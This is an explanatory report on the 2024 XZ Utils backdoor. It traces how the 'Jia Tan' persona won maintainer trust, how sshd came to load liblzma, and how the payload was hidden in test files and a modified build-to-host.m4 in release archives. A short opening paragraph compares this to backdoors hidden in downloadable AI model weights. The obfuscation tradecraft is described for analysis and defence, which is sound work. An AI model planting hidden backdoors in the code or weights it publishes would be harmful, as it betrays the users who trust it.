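# The 2024 XZ Utils backdoor and its parallel in AI model weights

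## What XZ Utils is and how it reaches an SSH server

The XZ Utils backdoor was an attempt, in early 2024, to gain secret access to Linux servers through a data compression package that most Linux systems include. A backdoor is a deliberately hidden function that gives whoever planted it access or control. "Jia Tan", an online persona whose real operator is unknown, had become a co-maintainer of XZ Utils and published two backdoored versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, in February and March 2024. The target was sshd, the OpenSSH server program that lets administrators log in to remote machines. Freund (2024), a Microsoft developer who had investigated slow logins, disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. According to Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential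 mitigation techniques*, anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run any command on an affected server with full administrator rights, without logging in.

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download the weights of many models, usually without the training data. People who run such a model rely on its publisher much as Linux users relied on the publisher of XZ Utils, and weights are far harder to read than source code. The XZ Utils backdoor is therefore a documented example of a risk they may face too.

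### A small project with a wide reach

XZ Utils shrinks files and restores them exactly. Its two main parts are xz, a command that people type, and liblzma, a library that other programs use to do the same work. Lasse Collin designed the file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reports that the compressed files were about 70% of the size of those made by gzip, the older standard tool. Largely because of that saving, the installers dpkg and rpm, which put software onto Debian-type and Red Hat-type systems, came to rely on the format. So did the Linux kernel, which can use it to unpack itself when a machine starts.

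Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use XZ Utils, according to a dependency analysis cited in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). That number is a poor measure of how many packages the attack put at risk, because the malicious code targeted one program.

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes XZ Utils as a quiet project with around ten active members on its chat channel and a single developer, Lasse Collin, who had been in charge since 2009. In June 2022, when strangers pressured him about slow progress, Collin reminded them that it was "an unpaid hobby project".

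### From upstream to a user's machine

Most Linux users get software such as XZ Utils from a distribution rather than from the project's own website. A distribution is an organisation, such as Debian or Fedora, that assembles a complete system from thousands of separate projects. The original project is "upstream" of the distribution. *The XZ Utils Backdoor*, a set of lecture slides by Farmer, points out that a distribution's packagers prepare components they do not maintain themselves. Version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils took this usual route from upstream to distribution.

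The route begins in the repository, the public, versioned record of the project's files. Every change enters it as a commit, which records what changed, when, and under whose name. An outsider can only propose a change. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes and publish releases, reads the proposal and then merges or rejects it. This review is probably the closest reading the code gets on the route, but it applies only to outsiders' changes. Once Collin had made Tan a co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024). Tan first merged a batch of changes directly on 30 December 2022. From then on, Tan's code was checked only if other people chose to read it afterwards, and Tan put most of the malicious code in binary test files, which contained little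 they could read.

To make a release, a maintainer gives one state of the repository a version number and publishes an archive of source files, called a tarball. The archive often contains extra files that are not in the repository. XZ Utils, like most complex Unix software, uses GNU autoconf, a tool that takes a short description by the developers and generates a long script named "configure", which works out how to build the program on a particular machine. *The xz attack shell script* explains that this script and its supporting files usually go into the archive but not the repository. A packager who compares the two will therefore find differences even in a legitimate release. Tan altered one of these extra files in the archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and the attack code in the repository did nothing without that altered file.

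The maintainer also signs the archive. A digital signature is a short block of data that the signer computes from the file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This stops a stranger from swapping the archive on a download server, but it gives no protection against a malicious signer. *xz backdoor*, which Collin wrote under his account name Larhzu, states that Tan created and signed both malicious archives, so a packager who checked the signatures would have found them valid. Tan never had access to Collin's own server but didn't need it, because the releases went out through GitHub, a hosting service where Tan had the necessary rights.

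At the distribution, a packager downloads the archive, adds instructions for building it on that system and sends it to the build machines. Lins and colleagues explain that before a packager's cryptographic key enters Debian's official collection, other members must meet the person, check physical proof of identity and sign the key. "Jia Tan" faced no comparable check before gaining the right to publish XZ Utils, so Debian could know exactly who had packaged 5.6.0 without knowing who had written it.

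The next step is the build, the automated process that turns source files into a program or library. Build machines run the configure script and whatever it calls, including any malicious step. Here the altered file in the archive pulled the hidden code out of the test files and put it into liblzma. According to *xz Backdoor CVE-2024-3094*, written by Arasaratnam, Pursell and colleagues (2024) for the Open Source Security Foundation, this happened only when the build was producing a Debian or Red Hat package, for the x86-64 processors common in servers, with the GNU compiler and linker. Someone who compiled the same archive outside the packaging process would have got a clean library. Freund thought the packaging condition was likely there to frustrate investigators.

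A finished package reaches users in stages. Debian added 5.6.0 to "unstable", its branch for the newest software, on 26 February and to "testing" on 5 March. It never reached "stable", the branch for people who want a system that seldom changes. Arasaratnam and colleagues credit this staging with limiting the compromised packages to a narrow set of systems. The check at this stage is that early adopters use the new version for a while and may notice a problem.

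Finally, the installer on the user's machine verifies that the package came from the distribution and copies liblzma into place. Every program on the machine that needs the library then loads that same file.

### How liblzma ended up inside sshd

A shared library is a file of functions that many programs can use without each keeping its own copy. When a program starts, a part of the operating system called the dynamic loader finds the libraries it needs and loads them into the program's memory, along with any other libraries that those libraries need. All of this code then runs inside the program, with the program's privileges.

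A library's code can also run very early. *Identifying dependencies used via dlopen()* (Alden, 2024) covered the debate about such dependencies for the Linux news site LWN. One reader replied that the main problem was start-up itself, because the loader can run code from a library even if the program never uses that library. Another observed that a compression library needs no more access than "input data goes here, output data goes here". Ordinary loading gives it far more. Inside sshd, which needs administrator rights to log other people in, the library gets those rights too.

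OpenSSH does not use liblzma. The connection came from systemd, the service manager that starts and stops background programs on many Linux systems. A service is supposed to send systemd a message once it is running. The preferred way, as Przymus and Durieux explain, is to call the function sd_notify in the library libsystemd. OpenSSH's developers had not built this in, so Debian, Fedora and several other distributions changed the source code of their copies to make sshd load libsystemd.

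In *A backdoor in xz*, a discussion on LWN, cjwatson (2024) wrote that he saw no prospect of OpenSSH's developers accepting the systemd patch, because they come from BSD, a separate family of Unix systems, and have no interest in systemd.

Sending a start-up message requires no compression. But libsystemd also contains functions for reading the journal, the log that systemd keeps, and journal files may be compressed. That is why the library depended on liblzma, according to a systemd developer in the same discussion, bluca (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*. The whole chain was therefore:

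sshd → libsystemd (to report that sshd has started) → liblzma (to read compressed logs, which sshd does not do)

Another participant asked whether a function as simple as notification belonged in the same library as journal reading. bluca answered that systemd had once kept such functions in separate libraries, but merged them because developers disliked having to choose among several similar ones. In his view the protocol was trivial, and a program that needed only the notification could implement it itself. cjwatson had been tempted to change the sshd patch to do this, but after looking at systemd's own version he called it "a pretty horrible amount of code" to copy in. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a program that only reports its start needs less than systemd's general-purpose function provides. The distributions had nevertheless chosen the convenience of using systemd's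 library, which also brought in a compression library.

Each of these decisions was reasonable on its own, and the risk was visible only to someone who looked at OpenSSH, systemd and XZ Utils together, as the attacker evidently did. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker probably picked XZ Utils because systemd depended on it. They add that its low-traffic repository with one developer made it even more attractive.

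Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not patch sshd in this way, so their sshd did not load liblzma through libsystemd and the backdoor had no route into it. SSH servers on Gentoo and Arch were not exposed, even though both distributions had picked up affected versions. Gentoo began to see crashes in 5.6.0 on the day of its release, apparently from an ordinary bug unrelated to the backdoor, and Arch was shipping 5.6.1 until it changed how it built the package on 28 March.

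A change to systemd was also about to break the chain at another point. On 29 February, five days after the release of 5.6.0, a contributor proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, and systemd merged the change on 5 March. With the change, libsystemd uses a function named dlopen() to load a compression library only when a program reads a journal file that needs it. The motive was smaller disk images, not security. Alden quotes systemd's Lennart Poettering, who wanted to leave optional components out of those images and conceded that package managers that read a program's list of required libraries no longer detect the ones it loads on demand.

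*Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that the change would have defeated the attack. Some observers suggest that news of it led Tan to hurry. This is speculation, but it fits the dates, since people had mentioned the plan publicly in late January. When the backdoor became public, no systemd release included the change yet, and a patched sshd still loaded liblzma.

The dates below come from that timeline, except for the last, which comes from Larhzu's own page.

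| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch to the XZ Utils mailing list |
| 30 December 2022 | Tan merges changes directly into the repository |
| 18 March 2023 | Tan builds a first release, version 5.4.2 |
| 24 February 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.0 with the backdoor |
| 5 March 2024 | Debian adds 5.6.0 to "testing"; systemd merges the change that drops the direct link to liblzma |
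| 9 March 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.1 with a revised backdoor |
| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund discloses the backdoor publicly, a day after warning the distributions in private |
| 29 May 2024 | Collin publishes clean releases |

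## How the attacker became a trusted maintainer

Releasing XZ Utils 5.6.0 required the authority to merge changes, sign archives and deal with packagers. "Jia Tan" gained these powers one at a time between 2022 and early 2024. Lasse Collin, until then the only maintainer, handed over most of them himself, for reasons that were sound given what he knew. "Tan" here refers to whoever used the account, which may have been one person or several.

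### A useful newcomer

The GitHub account JiaT75 dates from 26 January 2021, according to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky. Tan first approached XZ Utils nine months later, on 29 October 2021, by sending the project's mailing list a patch (a proposed change) that added a small settings file for text editors. A month later, Tan sent a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds, in which the same source code should always yield an identical program. On 7 February 2022, Collin merged Tan's first code change, which added extra safety checks to liblzma. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes these early patches as fine even in retrospect.

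Przymus and Durieux found that Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well, even when the changes were complicated. This probably helped Collin more than Tan's patches did, because a small fix may take an evening to write and nearly as long to review properly, and Collin had been doing the reviews alone.

Tan's work outside XZ Utils was less clean. By November 2021, Tan had changed libarchive, a library that reads and writes archive files. The change replaced a function that strips control characters, invisible codes that can alter what a terminal displays, from error messages with one that lets them through. Tavis Ormandy, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server*, thought the change pretty minor but a bit suspicious in light of what followed, and libarchive has since reverted it. James (2024), writing on a Fedora mailing list, noted that the account had committed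 nothing to libarchive since that November. Collin had no particular reason to look at Tan's work there. Tan may have been testing how closely a busy project's maintainers review small changes, or may just have been careless.

### The complaints of 2022

By April 2022 Collin had accepted four of Tan's patches. Tan sent another on 19 April, and within days a persona named "Jigar Kumar" was complaining that it had not been merged. The email headers that Securelist reproduces date the first complaint to 27 April, but the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* gives 22 April. Kumar sent six such messages across two threads by late June. The early ones complained that releases were so infrequent that users would wait years for Tan's feature.

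"Dennis Ens" appeared on 19 May and politely asked whether XZ for Java, a separate version that Collin also looked after, was still maintained. The question was reasonable, because the last update was more than a year old. Collin apologised the same day for being slow. He wrote that Tan had been helping him off the mailing list and "might have a bigger role in the future", because Collin's own resources were too limited and something had to change.

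The tone hardened on 7 June, when Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer, and that the current one had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that his ability to care had been limited, "mostly due to longterm mental health issues". He also called XZ Utils an unpaid hobby project and again mentioned a bigger role for Tan. Six days later Kumar accused Collin of choking his own repository and asked why the change of maintainer should wait for version 5.4.0.

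On 21 June Ens used what Collin had disclosed, saying he was sorry about the mental health issues, telling Collin to be aware of his own limits, and suggesting that he give up either the C version or the Java one because "the community desires more". The next day Kumar asked Tan directly why Tan could not simply commit the waiting patch. Collin replied on 29 June that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was under way.

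When Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan, he had received only a couple of grumbles from Kumar and one question from Ens. The hostile messages came later, in June. Collin probably got the idea because Tan was helping him, and the June messages then made each further week of delay look like a failing on his part. Every complaint called for a new maintainer, and Tan was the only candidate doing the work. Tan, meanwhile, was never rude to him on the list and kept sending patches.

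All of these messages are in a public archive. The evidence that one operator or team wrote them is circumstantial but good. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* relays the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, and they never appeared on the XZ mailing list again. Securelist adds that the three personas used free email accounts with similar naming schemes and made similar spelling and grammar mistakes.

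This evidence is not conclusive, but it is better explained by coordination than by coincidence. Kumar and Ens each pushed for the same unusual outcome in the same weeks, with no trace of either before or since. However, impatient users of free software do write like Kumar, and plenty of people join a mailing list for one question and leave. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new participants on the XZ list in this period, in addition to 29 earlier ones, and six of the eight were active only then. They found no direct link between the accounts.

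*Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a Debian mailing list thread, quotes a message Russ Allbery wrote on the night of the disclosure. Allbery said that Collin had tried to do exactly what people advise an overloaded maintainer to do. He had looked for a co-maintainer, and he had not blocked work merely because he lacked the time to vet all of it. Allbery called this a sad irony, since fear of such an outcome is why many maintainers refuse help and leave would-be helpers to start a rival copy of the project. But refusing help would have left the project with one tired volunteer, and no one could have shown him at the time that he had avoided an attack.

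### Authority changes hands

Tan gained standing in the project before gaining permissions. By September 2022 Tan was answering questions on the mailing list about the contents and release date of version 5.4.0. The project was also moving to GitHub, and sources disagree about Tan's role in the move. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Tan joined the Tukaani organisation, the shared GitHub account that owns the project's repositories, on 28 October 2022. Przymus and Durieux write that Tan created both the organisation and the XZ repository on 12 December, which would have made Tan the owner of the project's GitHub organisation from its first day.

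On 30 December 2022, Tan merged a batch of changes directly, which is the first public proof that he had commit access. Tan had earned that access with fourteen months of competent work. Collin kept reading Tan's code, but now he did so after it was merged. His later review of Tan's commits, published on the project's website, Tukaani, records a memory leak that Collin fixed a few days after Tan's commit, and a mistake that got in only because Collin's warning in the chat came slightly too late. The two argued like ordinary colleagues. Tan wanted some additions to the library's interface that Collin found useless, and Collin wrote that Tan "kept insisting on them so eventually I gave in". Collin never reviewed anything in the directory that holds the project's GitHub settings.

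**Receiving bug reports.** On 30 November 2022 Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that forwarded to both him and Tan. Maintainers normally share this work, but the change also let Tan see any report of odd behaviour as soon as Collin did, with a chance to answer first. On 20 March 2023 Tan changed the settings of oss-fuzz, a Google service that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them malformed data, so that its reports for XZ Utils went to Tan. Przymus and Durieux add that Tan wrote a template for GitHub bug reports that gave Tan's address instead of Collin's.

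**Signing releases.** Accounts of Tan's first release differ. Przymus and Durieux date it to December 2022, and the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates it to 18 March 2023, with version 5.4.2. Collin's notes for Tukaani resolve most of the disagreement. Tan signed the 5.4.2 tag, which labels one state of the repository as that version, but Collin created and signed the archive that people downloaded. The first archives Tan made were 5.2.12 and 5.4.3. This matters because the attack depended on a file that was in the archive but not in the repository, and someone who signs only tags cannot add such a file. Tan was able to add one by about the beginning of May 2023. According to Persson, also writing on a Fedora list, Fedora updated its package to 5.4.3 on 4 May and added Tan's public key to it, so archives signed by Tan would pass Fedora's check from then on.

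Tan made five releases before the malicious ones, and Collin has since checked all of them and found them clean. Collin had also noticed problems with two of them at the time. One compressed copy of 5.4.4 was far too big, so he had Tan redo it. In 5.4.5, the files inside the archive had the wrong ownership details, and Tan would not admit to the obvious cause, a mistake in the command that builds the archive. Collin compared the archive with one he had made himself, found nothing else wrong, and let the release go ahead. The same comparison on 5.6.0 might have revealed the altered file. Collin has promised an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but in his statement for Tukaani (2024) he would not estimate when it would be ready.

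On 19 January 2024, Tan moved the XZ Utils home page to GitHub Pages, a free service that publishes a site from a repository. Collin had presumably set up the web address that pointed there. The move appeared to relieve him of another chore, since a static page on a free host is less work for a volunteer to maintain. It also gave Tan control of the page where packagers look for new versions and users look for contact details. Around the same time, Fedora changed the download source for its package from Collin's site to the GitHub releases, according to a message by Mikel Olasagasti that Persson quotes. Olasagasti gave no reason for the switch.

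On 22 June 2023 another persona, "Hans Jansen", sent two patches that let liblzma choose the fastest checksum routine for the processor when a program starts. Collin reworked the patches and Tan merged the result. The backdoor later used this feature to take hold early inside sshd. In July Tan disabled the feature in the oss-fuzz tests, saying it clashed with a memory checker. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* says both steps could have been innocent when they happened.

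By 2024 Collin trusted Tan almost completely. In late February a change to the build files included a stray full stop that silently disabled a check for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program may do. The repository lists Collin as the committer, and his review found no sign that anyone had forged committer names, so he apparently committed the sabotage without noticing it. On 20 March, nine days before the disclosure, he sent the Linux kernel developers a patch to *MAINTAINERS*, their list of responsible people, and wrote, "Nowadays Jia Tan is the other maintainer". If the patch had been accepted, Tan would have had recognised standing to propose changes to the kernel's own compression code.

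### Pushing the new versions into the distributions

Each distribution decides when to adopt a new version, and many are slow to update a compression library that already works. Tan therefore began a second campaign as soon as 5.6.0 was released, this time aimed at packagers.

Tan approached Fedora first. On 27 February 2024, three days after releasing 5.6.0, Tan started emailing Richard W.M. Jones, a Fedora developer, to get the new version into Fedora 40. A week later, testers on Red Hat systems saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for misuse of memory. A fault in the backdoor caused the errors, which came from the point where the hidden code began to run. On 9 March Tan published 5.6.1, which fixed the fault but still contained a backdoor. Anyone with 5.6.0 now had a genuine reason to install it.

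"Hans Jansen" took the argument to Debian on 25 March, after nine months of silence, when he filed a request for someone to sponsor an upload of 5.6.1. He proposed it as a non-maintainer upload, Debian's term for a new package version from someone other than the package's named maintainer. Two more personas, "krygorin4545" and "misoeater91", backed him the following day. Both said they had run into the Valgrind errors, and one thanked Hans by name. Like the addresses used in 2022, theirs combined a name and some digits at a free email service.

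Thorsten Glaser, a Debian developer, objected because he disliked non-maintainer uploads that brought in whole new upstream versions. He asked the package's maintainer whether he was still active and well. krygorin4545 answered the next day, 27 March, that this was no time for a policy debate, that the named maintainer had uploaded nothing in five years, and that Fedora had fixed the bug weeks earlier. Debian took 5.6.1 that same day. On 28 March Tan asked Ubuntu to copy it from Debian, and Andres Freund privately warned the distributions within hours of that request.

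The same method had worked on Collin. Strangers again claimed to speak for frustrated users and cited a volunteer's long absence as a reason to hurry. But in 2022 the complaints had built up over two months around a contributor who was doing real work, whereas Jansen had made one contribution and his supporters had made none. It is unclear whether their messages influenced Debian at all, since it had carried 5.6.0 for a month and had an ordinary reason to want the fix. After the disclosure, Jones wrote in the message that James quotes that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not the names of real people.

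Przymus and Durieux are more careful about Jansen and leave open whether his 2023 patches were a real improvement or part of the plan. They also connect the attack's timing with releases that Red Hat and Debian were preparing for the spring. That is a guess based on dates, as is the rival suggestion that the coming change in systemd forced Tan to act.

### Measuring Tan's work

Published figures for Tan's contributions range from eight to more than a thousand, mostly because they measure different things. Fixes made for the next version of XZ Utils also go onto separate branches for older versions, and each copy is a separate commit. Every commit also names both the author who wrote the change and the committer who entered it.

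Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, a message to a security mailing list, searched all branches at once and found 690 commits with Tan as author and 694 with Tan as committer. This method counted some changes twice. Of 14 commits that he listed in full, four are second copies of a change already on the list. Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, instead counted the individual files that each commit touched.

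| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,020 | All commits in the study's dataset, by any author | Przymus and Durieux |
| 690 | Commits with Tan as author, all branches, some changes counted twice | Colomar |
| 694 | Commits with Tan as committer, counted the same way | Colomar |
| Over 500 | Patches by Tan across several GitHub projects | Securelist |
| 697 | Changes to single files in Tan's commits, January 2022 to June 2024 | Welsh and colleagues |
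| 8 | Malicious commits | Przymus and Durieux |

The figures 694 and 697 are close only by coincidence. It is safest to say that Tan wrote several hundred changes to XZ Utils, about eight of them malicious. Collin arrived at the same eight when he considered removing the malicious files from the project's history.

Przymus and Durieux went through Tan's commits line by line and sorted them by type. Documentation and translations made up the largest share, ahead of source code. The commits shifted from code in 2022 to mostly maintenance in 2023 (translations, automated tests and the build system), then back to code in early 2024. Maintenance is useful work that other developers seldom read closely, so it gave Tan a long record at little risk. Some of it also seems to have taken little effort, as Tan updated translations into so many languages that the researchers suspect machine translation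 or copying from other projects.

Over the same period the project got healthier. In the phase that began with Tan's first accepted commit, 65 commits included thanks to someone for their help, compared with a median of 16 in earlier years. Seventeen people took part after the move to GitHub, and 24 in the next phase. Most of their accounts were created before 2021 and had believable histories, so they probably belonged to real developers who found the project easier to work with. Anyone judging XZ Utils by the usual signs would have correctly concluded that it was recovering from years of neglect. Przymus and Durieux accept that even in hindsight Tan's record is hard to tell from that of a keen and honest contributor.

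Welsh and colleagues looked for warning signs in the same history. Tan changed about 132 lines per file on average, and Collin about 47. Tan's importance in the network linking authors to the files they edit rose at several points, some of them close to the malicious commits. A few very large changes may have raised Tan's average, since the standard deviation is 492 lines. The period studied also runs to June 2024, so it includes two months of Collin's clean-up after Tan had gone. Tan's importance in the network peaked when the backdoor was added, but a warning then would have gained only days or weeks.

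### Who was behind the account

Colomar had counted the commits to look at their time zones. Git, the program that keeps the repository, records the local time on the author's and committer's computers with each commit, along with its offset from Universal Time (UTC). Of the 690 commits listing Tan as author, 676 had the offset +0800, which is used in places including China, Taiwan and the Philippines. Ten had +0300 and four had +0200.

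Colomar based a theory on the last 14. The +0300 commits all fell in summer and the +0200 commits in winter, so the computer's clock followed daylight saving time, which ruled out Moscow. He suspected Israel, and proposed that Tan might live in China and occasionally visit or work with an Israeli intelligence agency. On 27 June 2023, a commit at +0300 and another at +0800 were only an hour and a half apart. That was too short for the journey, so he thought at least two people had used the account. Two of the odd commits, from February 2024, were unusually large, and he took them as a sign that work on the attack had sped up.

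Collin lives in Finland, which has the same winter and summer time offsets. Joey Hess, another developer, pointed out in reply that many of the odd commits had Tan as author but Collin as committer. In the same thread, Nossum (2024) asked everyone to wait for Collin, who had already hinted at "normal boring maintainer edits". Collin later confirmed this in his notes for Tukaani. He sometimes committed work under Tan's name by agreement, and some Git commands replace the original date with the date of the edit. The two large February commits were examples. Tan had written the first versions in April 2023 at Collin's request, and Collin made small corrections and committed them under Tan's name.

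Colomar accepted that the author dates might have such a cause, but he still pointed to four commits, all dated between 29 February and 5 March 2024, that listed Tan as *committer* at +0200. Two days later he withdrew these too. Tan had rebased some of Collin's commits, which means re-creating them on top of newer work, with an option that copies the author's date into the committer's field. For example, Collin wrote a change at 23:21:26 on 5 March and committed it about two minutes later. In Tan's copy, the commit time is also 23:21:26, at Collin's +0200. Colomar wrote that the four dates were "a red herring" and that everything Tan had done was consistently at +0800. Bachmeyer (2024), whose script had helped to expose the mistake, remarked that the red herring had already received a good deal of press.

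The remaining evidence, a computer set to the +0800 time zone, only weakly indicates where anybody was. Down (2024) objected on the first day that nothing validates these timestamps, and the list's moderator made the same point. A persona with a Singaporean or Malaysian name would also need that setting to be believable.

Bachmeyer looked at Tan's hours of work instead of the time-zone offsets, since keeping false hours for two years takes far more effort than changing a setting. About 85% of Tan's commits fell in the five hours from noon UTC, or about 91% if 2024 is left out. At +0800 that is 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. Bachmeyer thought these unlikely office hours and suspected an office much further west, with a fixed time for going home. Tan also worked on Friday nights and mostly took Sundays off, which did not fit an Israeli working week. But a volunteer in Singapore with a day job would also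 write code from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m., so the pattern fits the cover story as well as it fits a hidden office. Bachmeyer's results differed from earlier ones, and he said he was not yet fully confident of the analysis.

Commit times alone are weak evidence that several people were behind Tan's account. Tan committed the malicious code on 23–26 February and 8–9 March 2024, at hours that did not match earlier habits. Securelist lists three possible reasons: a second person used the account, the usual person was in a rush, or part of a team needed to work outside the normal day. Welsh and colleagues plotted the same hours and found that harmless commits had sometimes come at odd times too, for instance in January 2023.

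The researchers also used writing style to estimate how many people wrote as Tan. They measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary in Tan's GitHub issues, then used a clustering algorithm to group the texts. The texts separated most clearly into two groups, one more common in early 2023 and the other from the middle of that year, and the paper suggests that two people may have been writing. This evidence is weak because the algorithm will divide any set of texts into as many groups as the analyst requests, and one person writes differently when welcoming a contributor than when chasing a bug. The paper reports no test on a known single author, such as Collin, to show how much variation to expect. It also associates the second, more negative group with the pressure on Collin, although Kumar and Ens had written their emails a year earlier.

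Tan's internet connection doesn't help either. On 29 March 2024, the day of the disclosure, an account that was probably Tan's joined the project's chat channel through a commercial VPN, a service that relays traffic so that its own address appears in place of the user's. The VPN address was in Singapore, as one would expect from someone maintaining that persona.

The public record contains accounts, messages, commits and signatures. Everything about the people behind them is inference, and more than one explanation fits. Securelist considers that a small team ran the whole operation for three years, or that one person managed all the personas. It also considers that Tan was a genuine developer who earned the position honestly before a team got control of him early in 2024, and that Kumar and Ens had merely happened to complain. Persson raised a similar idea in the first days, that someone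 had broken into an honest developer's accounts and stolen the signing key. Freund had doubted a break-in from the start, because Tan had spent weeks publicly discussing supposed fixes with other projects. Jansen's return is also hard to reconcile with the honest-developer explanation, because he had supplied useful groundwork in June 2023, months before the supposed takeover, and then came back to promote the result.

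Many commentators have assumed a government was responsible. The attacker spent more than two years on a single library with no visible income from it, kept up several personas, and produced a backdoor that only the holder of one secret key could use. Securelist compares the operation with those of well-resourced espionage groups, above all the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders inserted malicious code into a company's software as it was being built. Securelist also calls the execution somewhat clumsy. Bachmeyer leaned towards a state himself, but pointed out that a competent intelligence service tests its malware well enough to avoid being caught this way.

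The effort involved is also weaker evidence of a state attacker than it seems. Most of Tan's output was documentation, translation and upkeep, done in about five hours a day. One skilled person or a criminal group hoping to sell access to servers could have done that. A state is probably still the most likely single explanation, because few others would pay for years of work with so uncertain a reward, but this is a judgement about motive, and no published technical evidence points to a particular country.

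No one has publicly established who the attacker was. According to *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the attack, the operator "has never been identified" as of July 2026 and may never be.

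## How the malicious code was hidden in test files and release archives

By early 2024, Tan could add any file to the repository and could also build and sign the archives that distributions download. The attack needed both kinds of access. Tan put the malicious code in the repository, disguised as sample data for tests, and put the script that unpacks it only in the release archives. Nothing in the repository ran this data as code, and someone who read the extra files in the archive would have found a few odd lines in a build script.

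### Why a compression library keeps broken files

Software that decompresses files has to handle bad input, such as a file damaged by a failing disk or crafted to crash the program that opens it. Developers of decompression libraries therefore collect samples of good and bad input and run the library on all of them after a change to catch mistakes.

*xz Test Files*, an older copy of the README for the XZ Utils test collection, sorts the samples by the first word of their names. A "good" file must decompress without error. An "unsupported" file is sound but uses a feature the format does not yet have. A "bad" file must make the decoder report an error, and many contain one carefully placed fault. One has a single wrong byte in the marker that identifies the format. Another stores a size in two bytes when one would be enough, and the decoder must reject it for that reason rather than because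 the size does not match the data. The collection also includes a file that may crash the listing command in version 5.0.3 and earlier, so keeping it guards against that bug returning.

A working compressor never writes test files like these, so people make them by hand. According to the README, many of the samples were made this way, "thus there is no better 'source code' than the files themselves". That sentence is true and was there long before Tan arrived, but without source code nobody can review the samples properly. A sceptical developer can check an ordinary program by recompiling its source and comparing the results, but with a hand-made sample can only look at the bytes in a hex editor or run the tests and see that they pass. The only other guide to the contents is a short description in the README, which the person who adds the file can also write.

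The legitimate test files even included compiled machine code. XZ Utils has filters that change program code so that it compresses better, and two tests from 2009 used small object files, for x86 and SPARC processors, as input. An object file is a compiled piece of a program that has not yet been linked to the other pieces. According to the XZ Utils release notes (2025), the project dropped both tests in 5.6.2, the clean-up release, because the object files were hard to reproduce, even though the package included the matching C source.

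### The two test files

Tan merged the malicious samples on 23 February 2024, the day before releasing 5.6.0. Two of them carried the attack.

The first, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz, has three streams, which are complete units of compressed data, one after another. In the README, Tan accurately described the first and third streams as valid and the data in the middle one as corrupt, but did not mention that the corruption was reversible. The middle stream was originally valid and contained a shell script, a list of commands for a Unix system to run. Tan had swapped certain byte values in it, and swapping them back would recover the script. The two valid streams contain the words "Hello" and "World" between hash signs, filler that a programmer might type into any test.

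The second file, good-large_compressed.lzma, decompresses without errors. Gynvael Coldwind analyzed the scripts in detail, and Solar Designer (2024) shared the analysis with the mailing list where Freund had disclosed the backdoor. Coldwind found that the decompressed data alternate between filler, starting with 1,024 copies of the letter A, and stretches that look random. The file is a believable test sample for a compressor because it mixes data that shrink easily with data that hardly shrink. The random-looking stretches held the payload and a second script when joined together.

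Freund and Lasse Collin disagree about whether the project's own tests ever used these files. Freund wrote that no test in 5.6.0 used them. In his review for Tukaani, Collin noted that the test script selects samples by name pattern, so adding a file with a matching name is enough to get it tested. Collin knows the test suite and is probably right, and Freund may have been looking for a test that mentions the files by name. Tan added such a test for 5.6.1. On Collin's account, both files would have passed, because the "bad" one does cause an error and the "good" one does decompress.

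Collin's review dates the first commit that prepared for the backdoor to January 2024. He also counts changes to some samples for RISC-V, a processor type, among the backdoor commits, although the known extraction steps read only the two files above. His own remark about the samples' dictionary size (how far back the compressor can look for repeated data) had given Tan "a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code".

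In his statement for Tukaani, Collin said the two files are harmless without the code that activates them. He deleted them from the current version but left them in the project's history, where their main drawback is that antivirus programs flag them.

### The script that was only in the archives

An XZ Utils archive legitimately differs from the repository in more than the configure script and its supporting files. The release command also refreshes and compiles the translation files and generates a change log, so that packagers can build the library with fewer tools installed. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?* (2025), an audit by a Debian developer, points out that nothing guarantees that an archive matches its repository. Some projects even strip out their test data, and if XZ Utils had done so, Tan would have had to hide the malicious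 code somewhere else.

*Security warning about xz library compromise*, a message to a mailing list for developers of compilers and related tools, attributes part of the attack to social engineering and part to the project's "not transparent and not reproducible" way of producing the archive and some of its build files.

Tan altered build-to-host.m4, a file from Gnulib, which is a collection of code that many projects share. The file normally translates directory names from the conventions of the machine that builds a program to those of the machine that will run it. Autoconf copies code from files like this one into the long configure script. The XZ Utils repository does not contain build-to-host.m4, because the release tools add it along with several similar files. In February 2024, Tan added its name to the repository's ignore list, which names files that Git should not track. Collin still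 considers that change correct.

Tan raised the file's serial number from 3 to 30, extended the copyright notice to 2024 and added some lines that are hard to read even for people who know the format. Several of them are misleading on purpose:

- A comment describes a search for standard build macros. The line below it searches for the marked test file.
- A variable with "prefix" in its name holds the end of the test file's name, "xz", which is also the name of the decompression program.
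- One step appears to tidy up line endings, but it passes the data on unchanged.

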